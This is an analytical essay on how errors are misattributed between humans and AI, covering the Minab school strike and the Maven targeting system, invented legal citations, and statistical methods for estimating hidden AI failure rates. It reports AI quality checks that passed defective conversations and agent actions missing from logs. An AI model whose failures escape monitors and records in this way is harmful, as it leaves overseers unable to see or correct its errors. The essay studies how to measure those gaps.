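| Investigator | Independent agency | NTSB or NHTSA for selected crashes, police for most | A colleague or manager |
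| Exposure | Airlines count flights and hours | Manufacturers needn't report miles | The vendor may count drafts |

A saved draft could show which words in Maria's email came from the machine, just as the separate records of tail commands on the Lion Air flight showed which ones were automatic. Saving text is also much cheaper than building a recorder that survives a crash. Independent investigation is harder to copy because it can take years. NHTSA spent more than two and a half years on the Autopilot case.

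A crash is obvious, so somebody checks the recorder. Nothing comparable draws attention to a symptom missing from a clinical note, so even with better records, people may have no reason to check the log.

These cases are precedents for how an operator can make a real mistake while the first account leaves out the machine's part. Investigators with the right data have repeatedly found both the mistake and the machine's part in it. The cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens with language models. MCAS wasn't a learning system, and the finding that 8% of suspected Autopilot crashes were unrelated to Autopilot or happened without it fully engaged is not evidence of how often people wrongly blame a language model.

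## Human errors wrongly blamed on AI

Records can also blame AI for human errors. Suppose Maria misreads the price list, quotes $180 and tells her manager that the assistant wrote the figure. If nobody saved the draft, the company will log an AI error that never happened. Correcting the company's count only for AI errors recorded as human errors would then make it less accurate.

### The school in Minab

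On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's south. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded the United States had struck the school with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, 123 of them children. Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more.

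People soon suspected Claude. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had used Claude for "target identification" among other tasks. Hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. The military used the model through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reported.

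Officials have said little about this on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI tools helped his staff sift data but that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Anonymous officials told The New York Times (2026) that a preliminary inquiry had found that Central Command officers set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still labelled the school as a military building. Investigators had considered whether an AI model was to blame, but the officials thought this unlikely and attributed the strike to human error. They couldn't yet explain why nobody had double-checked the data.

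Reporters found evidence that supported this account. The building was once part of a naval base, but satellite images showed that it had been fenced off from the base by 2016 and later had a playground. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a software tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argued that an AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

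In September, Bloomberg published a more complicated account, citing people involved in the internal review. As EconoTimes summarises it, military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, adds that some analysts had identified the changes at the site, and that the inquiry also blamed rushed timelines. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the strike.

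If Bloomberg's sources are right, the explanation "humans, not AI" was also too simple. The error was human by the origin test, because people had failed to update the record before Maven used it. Maven then passed the error on, much as Amazon's AI tool may have passed on bad advice from an old wiki page. The people who approved the target could still have caught it, but automation bias may have made them less likely to.

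The counterfactual test is harder to apply, because nobody outside the inquiry knows whether the military would have hit the school without Maven. A former senior defence official said in the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. The military also made this kind of mistake without AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA used outdated maps and supplied the wrong target data. But Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because the campaign moved so fast. If a slower process would have caught the error, Maven contributed to the strike even though it didn't make the original mistake.

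Claude's part is less clear than Maven's. The New York Times reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Heise concluded in *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role. It is also unclear who approved the target and whether anyone vetted the intelligence behind it. In July, senators demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by late October.

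Even the full findings may not show whether an AI contributed. When Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, investigated a death in an American strike in 2024, a military spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Without records of its use, investigators can neither show nor rule out that an AI contributed to a strike.

### Two database entries for one school

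The OECD's incident monitor, which uses language models to sort news articles, has an entry titled *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026). In the version of 19 March, eight days after the New York Times story, the summary stated that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", had "caused a fatal targeting error". But the explanation of the software's classification was about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. It classified the event as a hazard rather than an incident on the grounds that no harm had occurred, although the same page listed the type of harm as death.

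The articles behind the entry help explain the confusion. Of the six listed, only one described Claude as having led to the fatal error, according to the monitor's notes. The others covered Anthropic's policies, its dispute with the government and AI companies' hiring of weapons experts.

A second entry, OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), appeared in April and listed a school bombing among the results of Maven's recommendations. Its summary named Maven but not Claude, which is closer to Bloomberg's later account, although the entry went further by stating that Maven "directly contributed" to the strike. A researcher who counted both entries would probably count the same school twice, under two AI systems. Counting only incidents would exclude the entry that blamed Claude, but only because the software had also misclassified it.

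Careful publications can also spread unsupported claims. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) described AI's role in the strike as unclear, but the next sentence said that Central Command's preliminary assessment had found the school was on "an AI-generated target list". The New York Times' account of that assessment does not include this finding. Bloomberg's later reporting gave the claim some support, but in May the claim was more specific than the evidence published by then.

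### Errors that look like an AI's

People blamed AI for Minab partly because they knew the military was using it. In other cases, people blame AI because the mistake looks like one AI would make. In 2023, a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, became famous, and many people now take an invented citation as a sign of AI.

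An invented case is easy to detect, because the opposing lawyers search for it and find nothing. If an AI cites a real case but gets its meaning wrong, the search finds the case, and someone has to read the decision to notice the mistake. Even then, it looks like an ordinary slip by the lawyer who signed the brief, because lawyers were already misreading precedents before chatbots existed.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. It passed 500 cases in late 2025 and has grown since. A decision qualifies if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material an AI had made up. Decisions about filings that misrepresented real cases also qualify, but only if the court connected the mistake with AI. Charlotin does not try to cover every false citation or every use of AI in court. These criteria are sensible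 for studying how judges respond to hallucinations, but they make the database a poor guide to which mistakes AI makes most often.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose courts attribute every invented case to AI and every misread precedent to the lawyer.

| Mistake in a filing | Began with an AI | Began with a lawyer | Recorded as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Misread precedent | 100 | 200 | 0 |
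| Total | 200 | 205 | 105 |

The record wrongly attributes five errors to AI and misses 100 of AI's real errors. It also gives the impression that AI's only problem is inventing cases, although half of AI's errors in the example are misreadings.

If better models invented only five cases and misread only 50, the number of errors recorded as AI errors would fall from 105 to 10, or about 90%, and half of those 10 would be lawyers' errors. AI's real errors would fall from 200 to 55, or about 73%. The record would therefore exaggerate the improvement, and a larger share of the errors attributed to AI would be human. The same could happen wherever people recognise AI by something that newer models do less often.

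Courts sometimes have to infer that a lawyer used AI. In a 2025 case against the London borough of Haringey, a barrister cited five cases that didn't exist and denied having used AI. The High Court concluded that she had either deliberately included false citations or used AI and falsely denied it. The judges could find her conduct unacceptable without deciding which explanation was true, but whether the case belongs in a database of AI errors depends on the answer.

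### An 83.4% estimate for workplace incidents

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems misaligned with workers' needs caused 83.4% of workplace AI incidents. This seems to suggest that AI deserves most of the blame when something goes wrong. "Misaligned" here means that a system's traits differed from those workers would have preferred for the task. For example, a lawyer might want a practical system for legal research and get an imaginative one.

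The researchers started with all 1,256 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in November 2025. They used a language model to pick out the 286 that happened at work, and could match 214 of these to tasks on which they had surveyed workers' preferences. They judged that misaligned AI had caused 179 incidents, which is 83.6% of the 214 matched incidents and 63% of all 286 workplace incidents. The published figure differs slightly from 83.6%, so it may be based on a slightly different count.

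An incident counted as caused by misalignment if the news coverage showed the AI with the opposite trait to the one workers preferred, and if the incident would have been unlikely with an AI that had the preferred trait. *Mata v. Avianca* would probably meet both conditions, since a system that stuck to real cases would not have invented any. But the conditions cover only the AI. The incident would also not have happened if the lawyers had looked the cases up, so by the same counterfactual test, both the AI and the lawyers caused it.

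Every incident in the starting sample already had an AI implicated, so the study can't show what share of workplace errors AI causes. If Maria misreads a price list, her mistake isn't in the sample, and neither is an AI assistant's mistake that the company recorded as hers. The researchers looked only at AI failures and asked whether a more suitable AI would have prevented them, so it is unsurprising that a high share passed the test, although 35 of the 214 incidents failed it.

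The same caution applies to the trend they found. Incidents involving "imaginative" AI became more common as generative AI spread, and the legal sector stood out for them. AI systems may well have made more such mistakes, but people also recognise invented cases and journalists write about them, so a rise in invented cases would appear in the database sooner than a rise in misread precedents.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also attribute 74% of the misalignments to developers. This figure comes from a survey that asked 197 American developers which traits they would prefer. The researchers did not investigate the people who built the systems in the incidents. The figure may reflect a real difference between developers and workers, but it is weak evidence of who was at fault in any particular case.

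### Who gains from blaming AI

Maria might blame the assistant because "the AI got it wrong" sounds better than "I misread the list", especially if her employer made her use it. A lawyer who blames ChatGPT for a false citation may have more to gain, because admitting a failure to check is much less serious than admitting to forging a case.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, warns that if investigators confirm AI's role in the Minab strike, people will be tempted to blame the technology. She thinks this would distract from the Pentagon's decisions about how to choose targets. The previous administration had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, and the current one eliminated their positions. According to Bloomberg, specialists in civilian harm did not assess the school site before the strike.

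The officials who spoke to The New York Times, however, blamed human error instead of using AI as an excuse. They may have been right, but the Pentagon also has a reason to protect its AI programme, which it has continued to expand. Blaming one old database entry raises fewer questions about Maven than blaming staff who trusted the system too much. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone predicts this kind of account, so the officials' statements are not neutral evidence about AI's role.

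Journalists have a different incentive, because AI makes an old kind of mistake newsworthy. Crootof points to earlier American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and 10 civilians in 2021. She also cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Outdated data would have been a likely explanation for the Minab strike from the start, but the strike came days after a public quarrel over Claude, which made the chatbot's possible role a more interesting story. Later reports that blamed humans instead of AI were newsworthy for the same reason.

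### Finding out which mistake is more common

To compare the two kinds of misattribution, researchers need to sample errors without regard to who was blamed. In law, they could pick court filings at random, check every citation and quotation, and ask the firms to share their drafts and chat histories in confidence. They could then count the AI errors recorded as lawyers' errors and the lawyers' errors recorded as AI errors. Charlotin's database could help only with the second count.

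The number of mislabeled errors depends on the size of each group as well as how often its labels are wrong. Suppose a company has recorded 50 errors as AI errors and 1,000 as staff errors. If 20% of the AI labels are wrong, the company has blamed AI for 10 human mistakes. If just 1% of the staff errors began with an AI, it has also blamed staff for 10 AI mistakes, and the two cancel out in the totals. Where AI drafts much of the routine work and few records mention it, as in Maria's inbox, AI errors recorded as human will probably outnumber human errors recorded as AI.

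The balance could easily be different for rare, shocking events that journalists examine closely for any sign of AI. Even for driver assistance, where investigators have unusually good data, nobody can yet say which mistake is more common on American roads. NHTSA counted the crashes that people had wrongly linked to Autopilot, but nobody knows how many of the crashes that Lambert matched were caused by the system. Comparing the two mistakes would require investigating a random sample of both groups.

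## Estimating the true AI failure rate from incomplete records

Checking a random sample of recorded errors would show how often the labels are wrong, but not how often the AI fails, because most of its mistakes may never be recorded. To estimate that from the records, a company first has to decide which failure rate it wants, and then it needs several more numbers.

*Errors per draft* is the share of drafts that contain a mistake before anyone reviews them. Engineers need it to tell whether the assistant is improving. *Passed-on errors per use* is the share of uses in which a mistake gets past the reviewer. Managers can use it to judge how well the assistant and the staff perform together. *Harmful incidents per use* is the share of uses that end in harm, and regulators and insurers mostly care about this rate.

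The share of drafts the assistant gets wrong and the share of emails that go out wrong can move in opposite directions. Suppose the assistant gets 4% of drafts wrong and staff catch 60% of the errors, so 1.6% of emails go out wrong. An update halves the assistant's error rate to 2%, but staff come to trust it and their catch rate falls to 10%, so 1.8% of emails now go out wrong. The engineers could truthfully report that the error rate had halved, although customers were receiving slightly more incorrect emails.

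Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, similarly separate the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm and the average size of that harm, then multiply the three. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Better testing would have made the failure less likely, and a way to halt trading within minutes would have limited the damage. They also infer from the size of the loss that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing, but a single disaster can't show how often such deployments fail.

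### From 4,000 wrong drafts to 16 recorded AI incidents

An AI's mistake enters the count of AI incidents only if a reviewer misses it, somebody records what happened, and the record names the AI. Each step keeps a share of what the previous step left, so the shares multiply:

recorded AI incidents = n × e × (1 − c) × h × a

The values below are invented, and each wrong draft contains one error.

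| Symbol | Meaning | Value | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Number of uses | 100,000 | 100,000 drafts |
| e | Share of drafts with an error | 4% | 4,000 wrong drafts |
| c | Catch rate | 60% | 1,600 passed-on errors |
| h | Chance that a passed-on error becomes a recorded incident | 5% | 80 recorded incidents |
| a | Chance that the record names the AI | 20% | 16 recorded AI incidents |

There are 250 wrong drafts for every recorded AI incident. Wrong attribution explains a factor of 5, because only 16 of the 80 recorded incidents caused by AI were labelled as AI incidents. Review explains a factor of 2.5, because staff removed 2,400 errors before anyone used the drafts. The largest factor, 20, comes from errors that were passed on but never recorded as incidents. If the company labelled every recorded incident correctly, its count of AI incidents would rise from 16 to 80, which is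 still only 2% of the wrong drafts.

Hospitals have done worse than an h of 5%, even for injuries. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) searched the incident reports, complaints and legal claims of 14 Dutch hospitals for 498 adverse events that reviewers had found in 5,375 patient records from those hospitals. They found 18 of the events (3.6%). An adverse event was an injury from medical care that disabled or killed the patient or prolonged the hospital stay. The records date from 2004, long before AI drafting. Errors that injure nobody are probably reported even less often.

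A company can't work out the AI's error rate from the count of 16 alone. An assistant that gets only 1% of drafts wrong would produce the same count if nobody reviewed its work and 32% of the records named the AI. A company also shouldn't use one average for all errors in the formula if the errors differ a lot. Customers notice a wrong fee when the bill arrives but may never notice a missing deadline, so the company should calculate the two separately and add the results.

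### Labels that are wrong in both directions

The formula also leaves out human errors recorded as AI errors. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for both kinds of wrong label in 1978, for medical screening tests that miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones.

The correction uses three numbers. The first, p, is the share of all recorded errors that carry an AI label. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of AI-origin errors with that label, so it is the same as a in the undercount formula. *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of all other errors that correctly lack the label. As Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, the labels come partly from true cases and partly from false ones:

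p = Se × true share + (1 − Sp) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 errors and staff labelled 50 of them as AI errors, so p is 5%. Staff recognise only 20% of the AI's errors. If they never label a human error as an AI error, the AI made 250 of the errors, or 25%. With a specificity of 98%, the formula gives 0.03 / 0.18, or 16.7%. With a specificity of 95%, it gives zero.

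| | Specificity 98% | Specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|
| AI-origin errors | 167 | 0 |
| Of these, labelled AI | 33 | 0 |
| Other errors | 833 | 1,000 |
| Of these, labelled AI | 17 | 50 |
| Total labelled AI | 50 | 50 |

The company would see the same 50 labels if the AI caused a sixth of the errors and staff wrongly blamed it for 2% of the rest, or if the AI caused none and staff wrongly blamed it for 5%. So even if a company knows that staff overlook the AI four times out of five, it can't correct its count until it also measures how often they wrongly blame it.

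Measuring specificity precisely enough takes many cases. If the company investigated 200 errors that were certainly human and found an AI label on four, its best estimate of specificity would be 98%, with a plausible range of about 95% to 99%. Edwards and colleagues give a real example from an HIV survey in East Africa. A rapid test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%), and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. But the study that checked the test included only 32 people without HIV, so the standard error of the corrected figure was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the figure itself.

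In the company's case, the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is 0.18, so an error of one percentage point in p changes the estimated true share by more than five points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this denominator is small.

A corrected rate can fall below zero, which is impossible for a true rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one dataset came from three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative rates with zero. Reporting them is more useful, because a negative rate is a sign that chance has distorted the figures or that the assumed sensitivity and specificity don't fit the records.

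No correction works on a system that reports no failures, because scaling up zero still gives zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. An AI judge's notes on other conversations had often described such problems, but the check didn't use them. Similarly, the VA searched its safety reports and found no mention of AI. In both cases, researchers have to examine the work itself to estimate the failure rate.

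### Auditing a random sample of drafts

The most direct way to measure e is to pick saved drafts at random and have experts check them against the price list or the recording. This avoids h and a because it doesn't depend on whether anyone complained.

If auditors find 16 errors in 400 drafts, the best estimate of the error rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.5% to 6.4%. For 100,000 drafts, that means between 2,500 and 6,400 wrong ones. Even the low end is far more than the 16 recorded incidents. If auditors found no errors in 400 drafts, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.75%.

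A company can run such audits continuously, as Pinterest does. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has sampled the site's content every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. The system samples risky-looking posts more often, then weights the results to correct for this. A company could likewise audit a larger share of the emails that quote a fee. Pinterest's estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is a reason not to use reports as a substitute for audits.

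Pinterest uses a language model to judge most of the sampled posts, and its mistakes matter most when violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about half of its flags are false. Dobi and colleagues therefore suggest applying the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate.

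An audit can also be wrong because the auditors miss defects. When two people independently read 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, eight of which were among the first reader's 15. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed about, one of them had missed a real defect. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that such mistakes carry over into any AI judge that a company calibrates against human labels.

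What auditors count as an error can matter even more than how closely they look. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial AI scribes, producing 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of AI models then tried to refute the 5,898 most important ones. The panel upheld 618, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one upheld error.

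The researchers then rechecked a fifth of the notes, changing only the reviewer's instruction to a more lenient one. The share of possible errors that the reviewer upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of these notes contained an error, depending on the standard. A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 errors that the panel had upheld, so the strict count included few false alarms. But the physician also reviewed nine serious-looking errors that the panel had rejected and judged all nine to be genuine. The 31.3% figure is therefore better read as the rate under a strict standard than as the scribes' true error rate.

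Finally, an audit covers only the drafts that somebody kept. If the email program deletes a draft when the user rewrites it heavily, the worst drafts will be missing from the sample.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The same audit can provide a first estimate of the catch rate if the company also kept the emails that staff sent. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies do something similar by randomly sampling the AI's work and recording whether people found each defect during review, before release or after release. But the 16 errors in the 400 drafts are too few for a precise estimate. If staff had corrected 10 of them, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 81%.

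Planting errors produces more cases. The company replaces the correct fee with a wrong one in 100 drafts and counts how many the staff fix. It holds each email briefly after they press send so that no planted error reaches a customer. If they fix 60, the true share of errors they catch is plausibly between 50% and 69%. Combining the extremes of this range with those of the audit's range gives about 800 to 3,200 passed-on errors in 100,000 uses. The true number is probably nearer the middle, because both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once.

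This works only if people catch planted errors about as often as natural ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The systems found nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak made the errors subtler. On the final set, the best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Those scores depend on Litvak's choice of errors as well as on the systems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted subtle and blatant versions of several kinds of error, and almost every system caught more of the blatant ones.

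Litvak considers using the catch rate for planted errors to estimate how common natural errors are. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of some type, the number of natural errors they find could be multiplied by ten. But seven of the planted errors, all omissions, were missed by every system, and multiplying zero catches still gives zero. Multiplying Vibe Security Radar's case count by five to ten has a similar weakness for tools that never leave a signature.

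People may have different blind spots from AI reviewers. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' small experiment seemed no worse at catching omissions than at catching factual errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

A catch rate also depends on how much time reviewers have and what they expect to find. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts containing one wrong figure each and limited how many figures it could look up. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. In another test, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft when told that only 3% were.

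The reviewer was a machine, but Maria would plausibly behave the same way with forty messages waiting. A company should therefore plant errors on busy days as well as quiet ones. It should also plant them sparingly, because staff who keep finding wrong fees will start checking every fee, and the test will overstate how many errors they normally catch. Planting so few means the company will need months to collect 100 cases.

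### Comparing two incomplete lists

A company with no saved drafts to audit may still have two separate lists of AI errors. *Capture-recapture*, a method biologists developed to count wild animals, uses the overlap between the lists to estimate how many errors are on neither.

Suppose staff reported 60 AI errors that they noticed after sending, and customers' complaints led investigators to 40, with 12 on both lists. Staff had reported 12 of the 40 errors found through complaints, or 30%. If they also reported 30% of all the errors, there were 200 in total. The lists contain 88 different errors, so 112 are missing. Multiplying the errors found only by staff (48) by those found only through complaints (28) and dividing by the overlap (12) also gives 112. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses this formula.

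The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an error's chance of being on the other. If a customer's complaint prompts the employee to file a report, the overlap grows, and with 24 errors on both lists the estimate would fall to 100. If employees call customers about errors they notice and prevent complaints, the overlap shrinks, and with six errors on both lists the estimate would be 400. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* stresses that researchers can't test this assumption directly from two lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists.

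Estimates from two lists can be far too low, as the Dutch hospitals show. Of the 18 adverse events that appeared in any report, staff had reported 10 and patients or relatives nine, with one in common. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of the method for small samples, which adds one to each list's total and to the number in common, multiplies the totals, divides by the number in common, and subtracts one. Applied to the Dutch figures, it gives 54 events, with an upper limit of about 104, but the reviewers had found 498. Staff and families probably both notice the most obvious injuries, which would lower the estimate. The lists were also too short for the formula to give more than 109, even with no event in common.

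Longer lists don't help if the same thing causes both lists to miss an error. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied the method to AI agents' actions, including actions that never reached any log. In the main experiment, Theodoro shut down the programs that forwarded two activity logs, then compared the surviving entries with the final state of the system, such as the records the agents had changed. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting those as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

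With only the two activity logs, the interval was right in 10 of 277 runs. Both logs had gone down in the same outage, so their overlap revealed little about what both had missed. The same would be true of two AI auditors if they tended to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Theodoro also found that the method can fail without any warning in its output. In one simulation, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was hardly wider than before. In one setting, matching entries by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier reduced the success rate from 95% to 40%. A company would have this matching problem if it received two complaints about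 a $180 fee and couldn't tell whether they concerned the same email.

One remedy is to allow for some dependence between the two sources. Theodoro recalculated the main experiment on the assumption that appearing in one source could raise an action's odds of appearing in the other by up to half. The resulting range contained the true value in 271 of the 277 runs. Theodoro chose that limit after seeing the results, so it may not suit other systems. No limit helps with errors that neither staff nor customers could notice, such as the missing return deadline.

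### Bounds when reports are missing

A company can also calculate the lowest and highest AI failure rates that fit its records, instead of a single estimate. This makes each assumption visible. Srivastava and Sah point to the economist Charles Manski's work on this approach.

Suppose the company has 1,000 recorded errors but saved drafts for only 300, and the drafts show that 60 of those began with the AI. The other 700 could all be human or all be the AI's, so the AI's share of the total is between 6% and 76%. Assuming that the 700 resemble the 300 gives 20%, but the company might have kept drafts only in its most careful department, where the AI's share could be different. If the company assumes, for example, that the AI's share among the 700 is at most 40%, twice the share among the 300, the upper bound falls from 76% to 34%.

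A range of 6% to 76% is too wide to be much help in deciding whether to keep the assistant. It also covers only recorded errors. For passed-on errors that nobody recorded, the only upper limit without other data is the number of times people used the AI.

The lower bound can also be less certain than it looks. Mengesha and colleagues treat the harm in public incident databases as a "hard lower bound", which is right only if the entries correctly blame AI. They searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of those cases came from two entries about general patterns. One of the two was based on OpenAI's figures for users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, so the minimum was itself an estimate.

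### Why the count can rise while the AI improves

Some of these problems seem to matter less for trends. If a database misses 99% of AI errors every year, its count still doubles when errors double. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this argument when they say stable biases cancel out in comparisons over time. But disclosure habits change, which makes the bias unstable.

Suppose the company adds "AI draft" to its menu of causes, and the chance that a record names the AI rises from 20% to 40%. Over the same year, the assistant's error rate falls from 4% to 3%, and nothing else changes. Recorded AI incidents rise from 16 to 24. A newspaper could report this as a 50% increase in AI failures, even though the AI made a quarter fewer errors. The VA's planned AI category could have this effect on its reports. Recorded incidents could also fall while the error rate rises, if staff grow so used to the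 assistant that they stop mentioning it.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that public interest in AI tends to grow along with its use, so extra reporting can look like evidence that more use causes more incidents. Companies' own counts also rise when they invest in detecting misuse. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA says that even its long-established aviation reports can't be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend.

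Dividing by exposure doesn't remove this problem, and it adds more uncertainty. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots' rate of bad responses about suicide and self-harm fell between 2024 and 2025 while use grew. They then allowed their harm figures to be wrong by a factor of two and their exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. This gave a 59% chance that the rate had fallen while use grew, a 10% chance that the rate had risen, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive. These percentages are rough because the error factors were rough guesses.

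Repeated random audits are a better way to measure a trend because they don't depend on who chooses to report, but the auditors must keep the same standard. When Fox and colleagues relied on only one of their two main AI reviewers, the share of notes with an error was 27.8% with one and 54.8% with the other. A company that switched reviewers between audits could therefore see its measured error rate double without any change in the drafts. Rechecking some of last year's drafts with the new reviewer would show how much the two reviewers differ.

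## Which records would show the AI's part

Auditing drafts and investigating a single mistake both depend on the records people kept. Four sources can show that an AI took part in a piece of work, but they differ a lot in what they can prove.

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A person's recollection or disclosure | Someone believes that an AI helped | Whether they remember correctly and are telling the truth |
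| A label on the finished work | An AI tool took part somewhere | Which words it wrote |
| The saved draft and its edit history | Which words the AI wrote and what the person changed | What the AI had to work from, and whether the person read the draft |
| An agent's action log | What the agent did, when, and under whose permission | Why it did so |

### What people remember

Maria's manager could simply ask her whether the assistant wrote the $180. She might prefer not to say, but she also might not know.

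In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each participant came up with 40 ideas, each a few keywords long, and then wrote a sentence about each one. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot, so some sentences put the person's idea into the AI's words and others put the AI's idea into the person's words. About a week later, the participants saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered, they said whether they had used AI for the idea and for the wording.

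| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92% | 92% |
| With AI | With AI | 79% | 89% |
| Alone | With AI | 64% | 80% |
| With AI | Alone | 38% | 79% |

People were worst at remembering the source of mixed work. When they had put an AI's idea into their own words, they correctly credited the idea to the AI only 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, and usually claimed it as their own. Their confidence in these answers averaged about 80 out of 100, and the more confident answers were no more accurate.

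The mistakes went in both directions. Zindulka and colleagues estimated that people who had forgotten whether something came from them or the AI tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences. A company that relies on its staff's memory will therefore miss some AI errors and blame the AI for some human ones, even if all its staff are honest.

Editing an AI's draft is also mixed work, though the experiment differs from Maria's job. The participants had no reason to remember 40 short sentences about other people's problems, and nobody had complained about any of them. Maria might well remember an email she sent yesterday, but if the customer's bill arrives three weeks later, she'll have answered hundreds of other messages. A disclosure she made when she sent the email would be better evidence because it wouldn't depend on her memory.

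### Labels and the exemption for reviewed text

Software can add a label automatically, without relying on anyone's memory or honesty. A "drafted with AI" line under Maria's email would have given her colleague in complaints a reason to look further. But it couldn't have shown whether Maria or the assistant wrote the $180, and the colleague would soon stop noticing the line if every email from the company carried it. A default setting can also determine whether a label appears, as with the co-author lines in code repositories.

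Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The requirement doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

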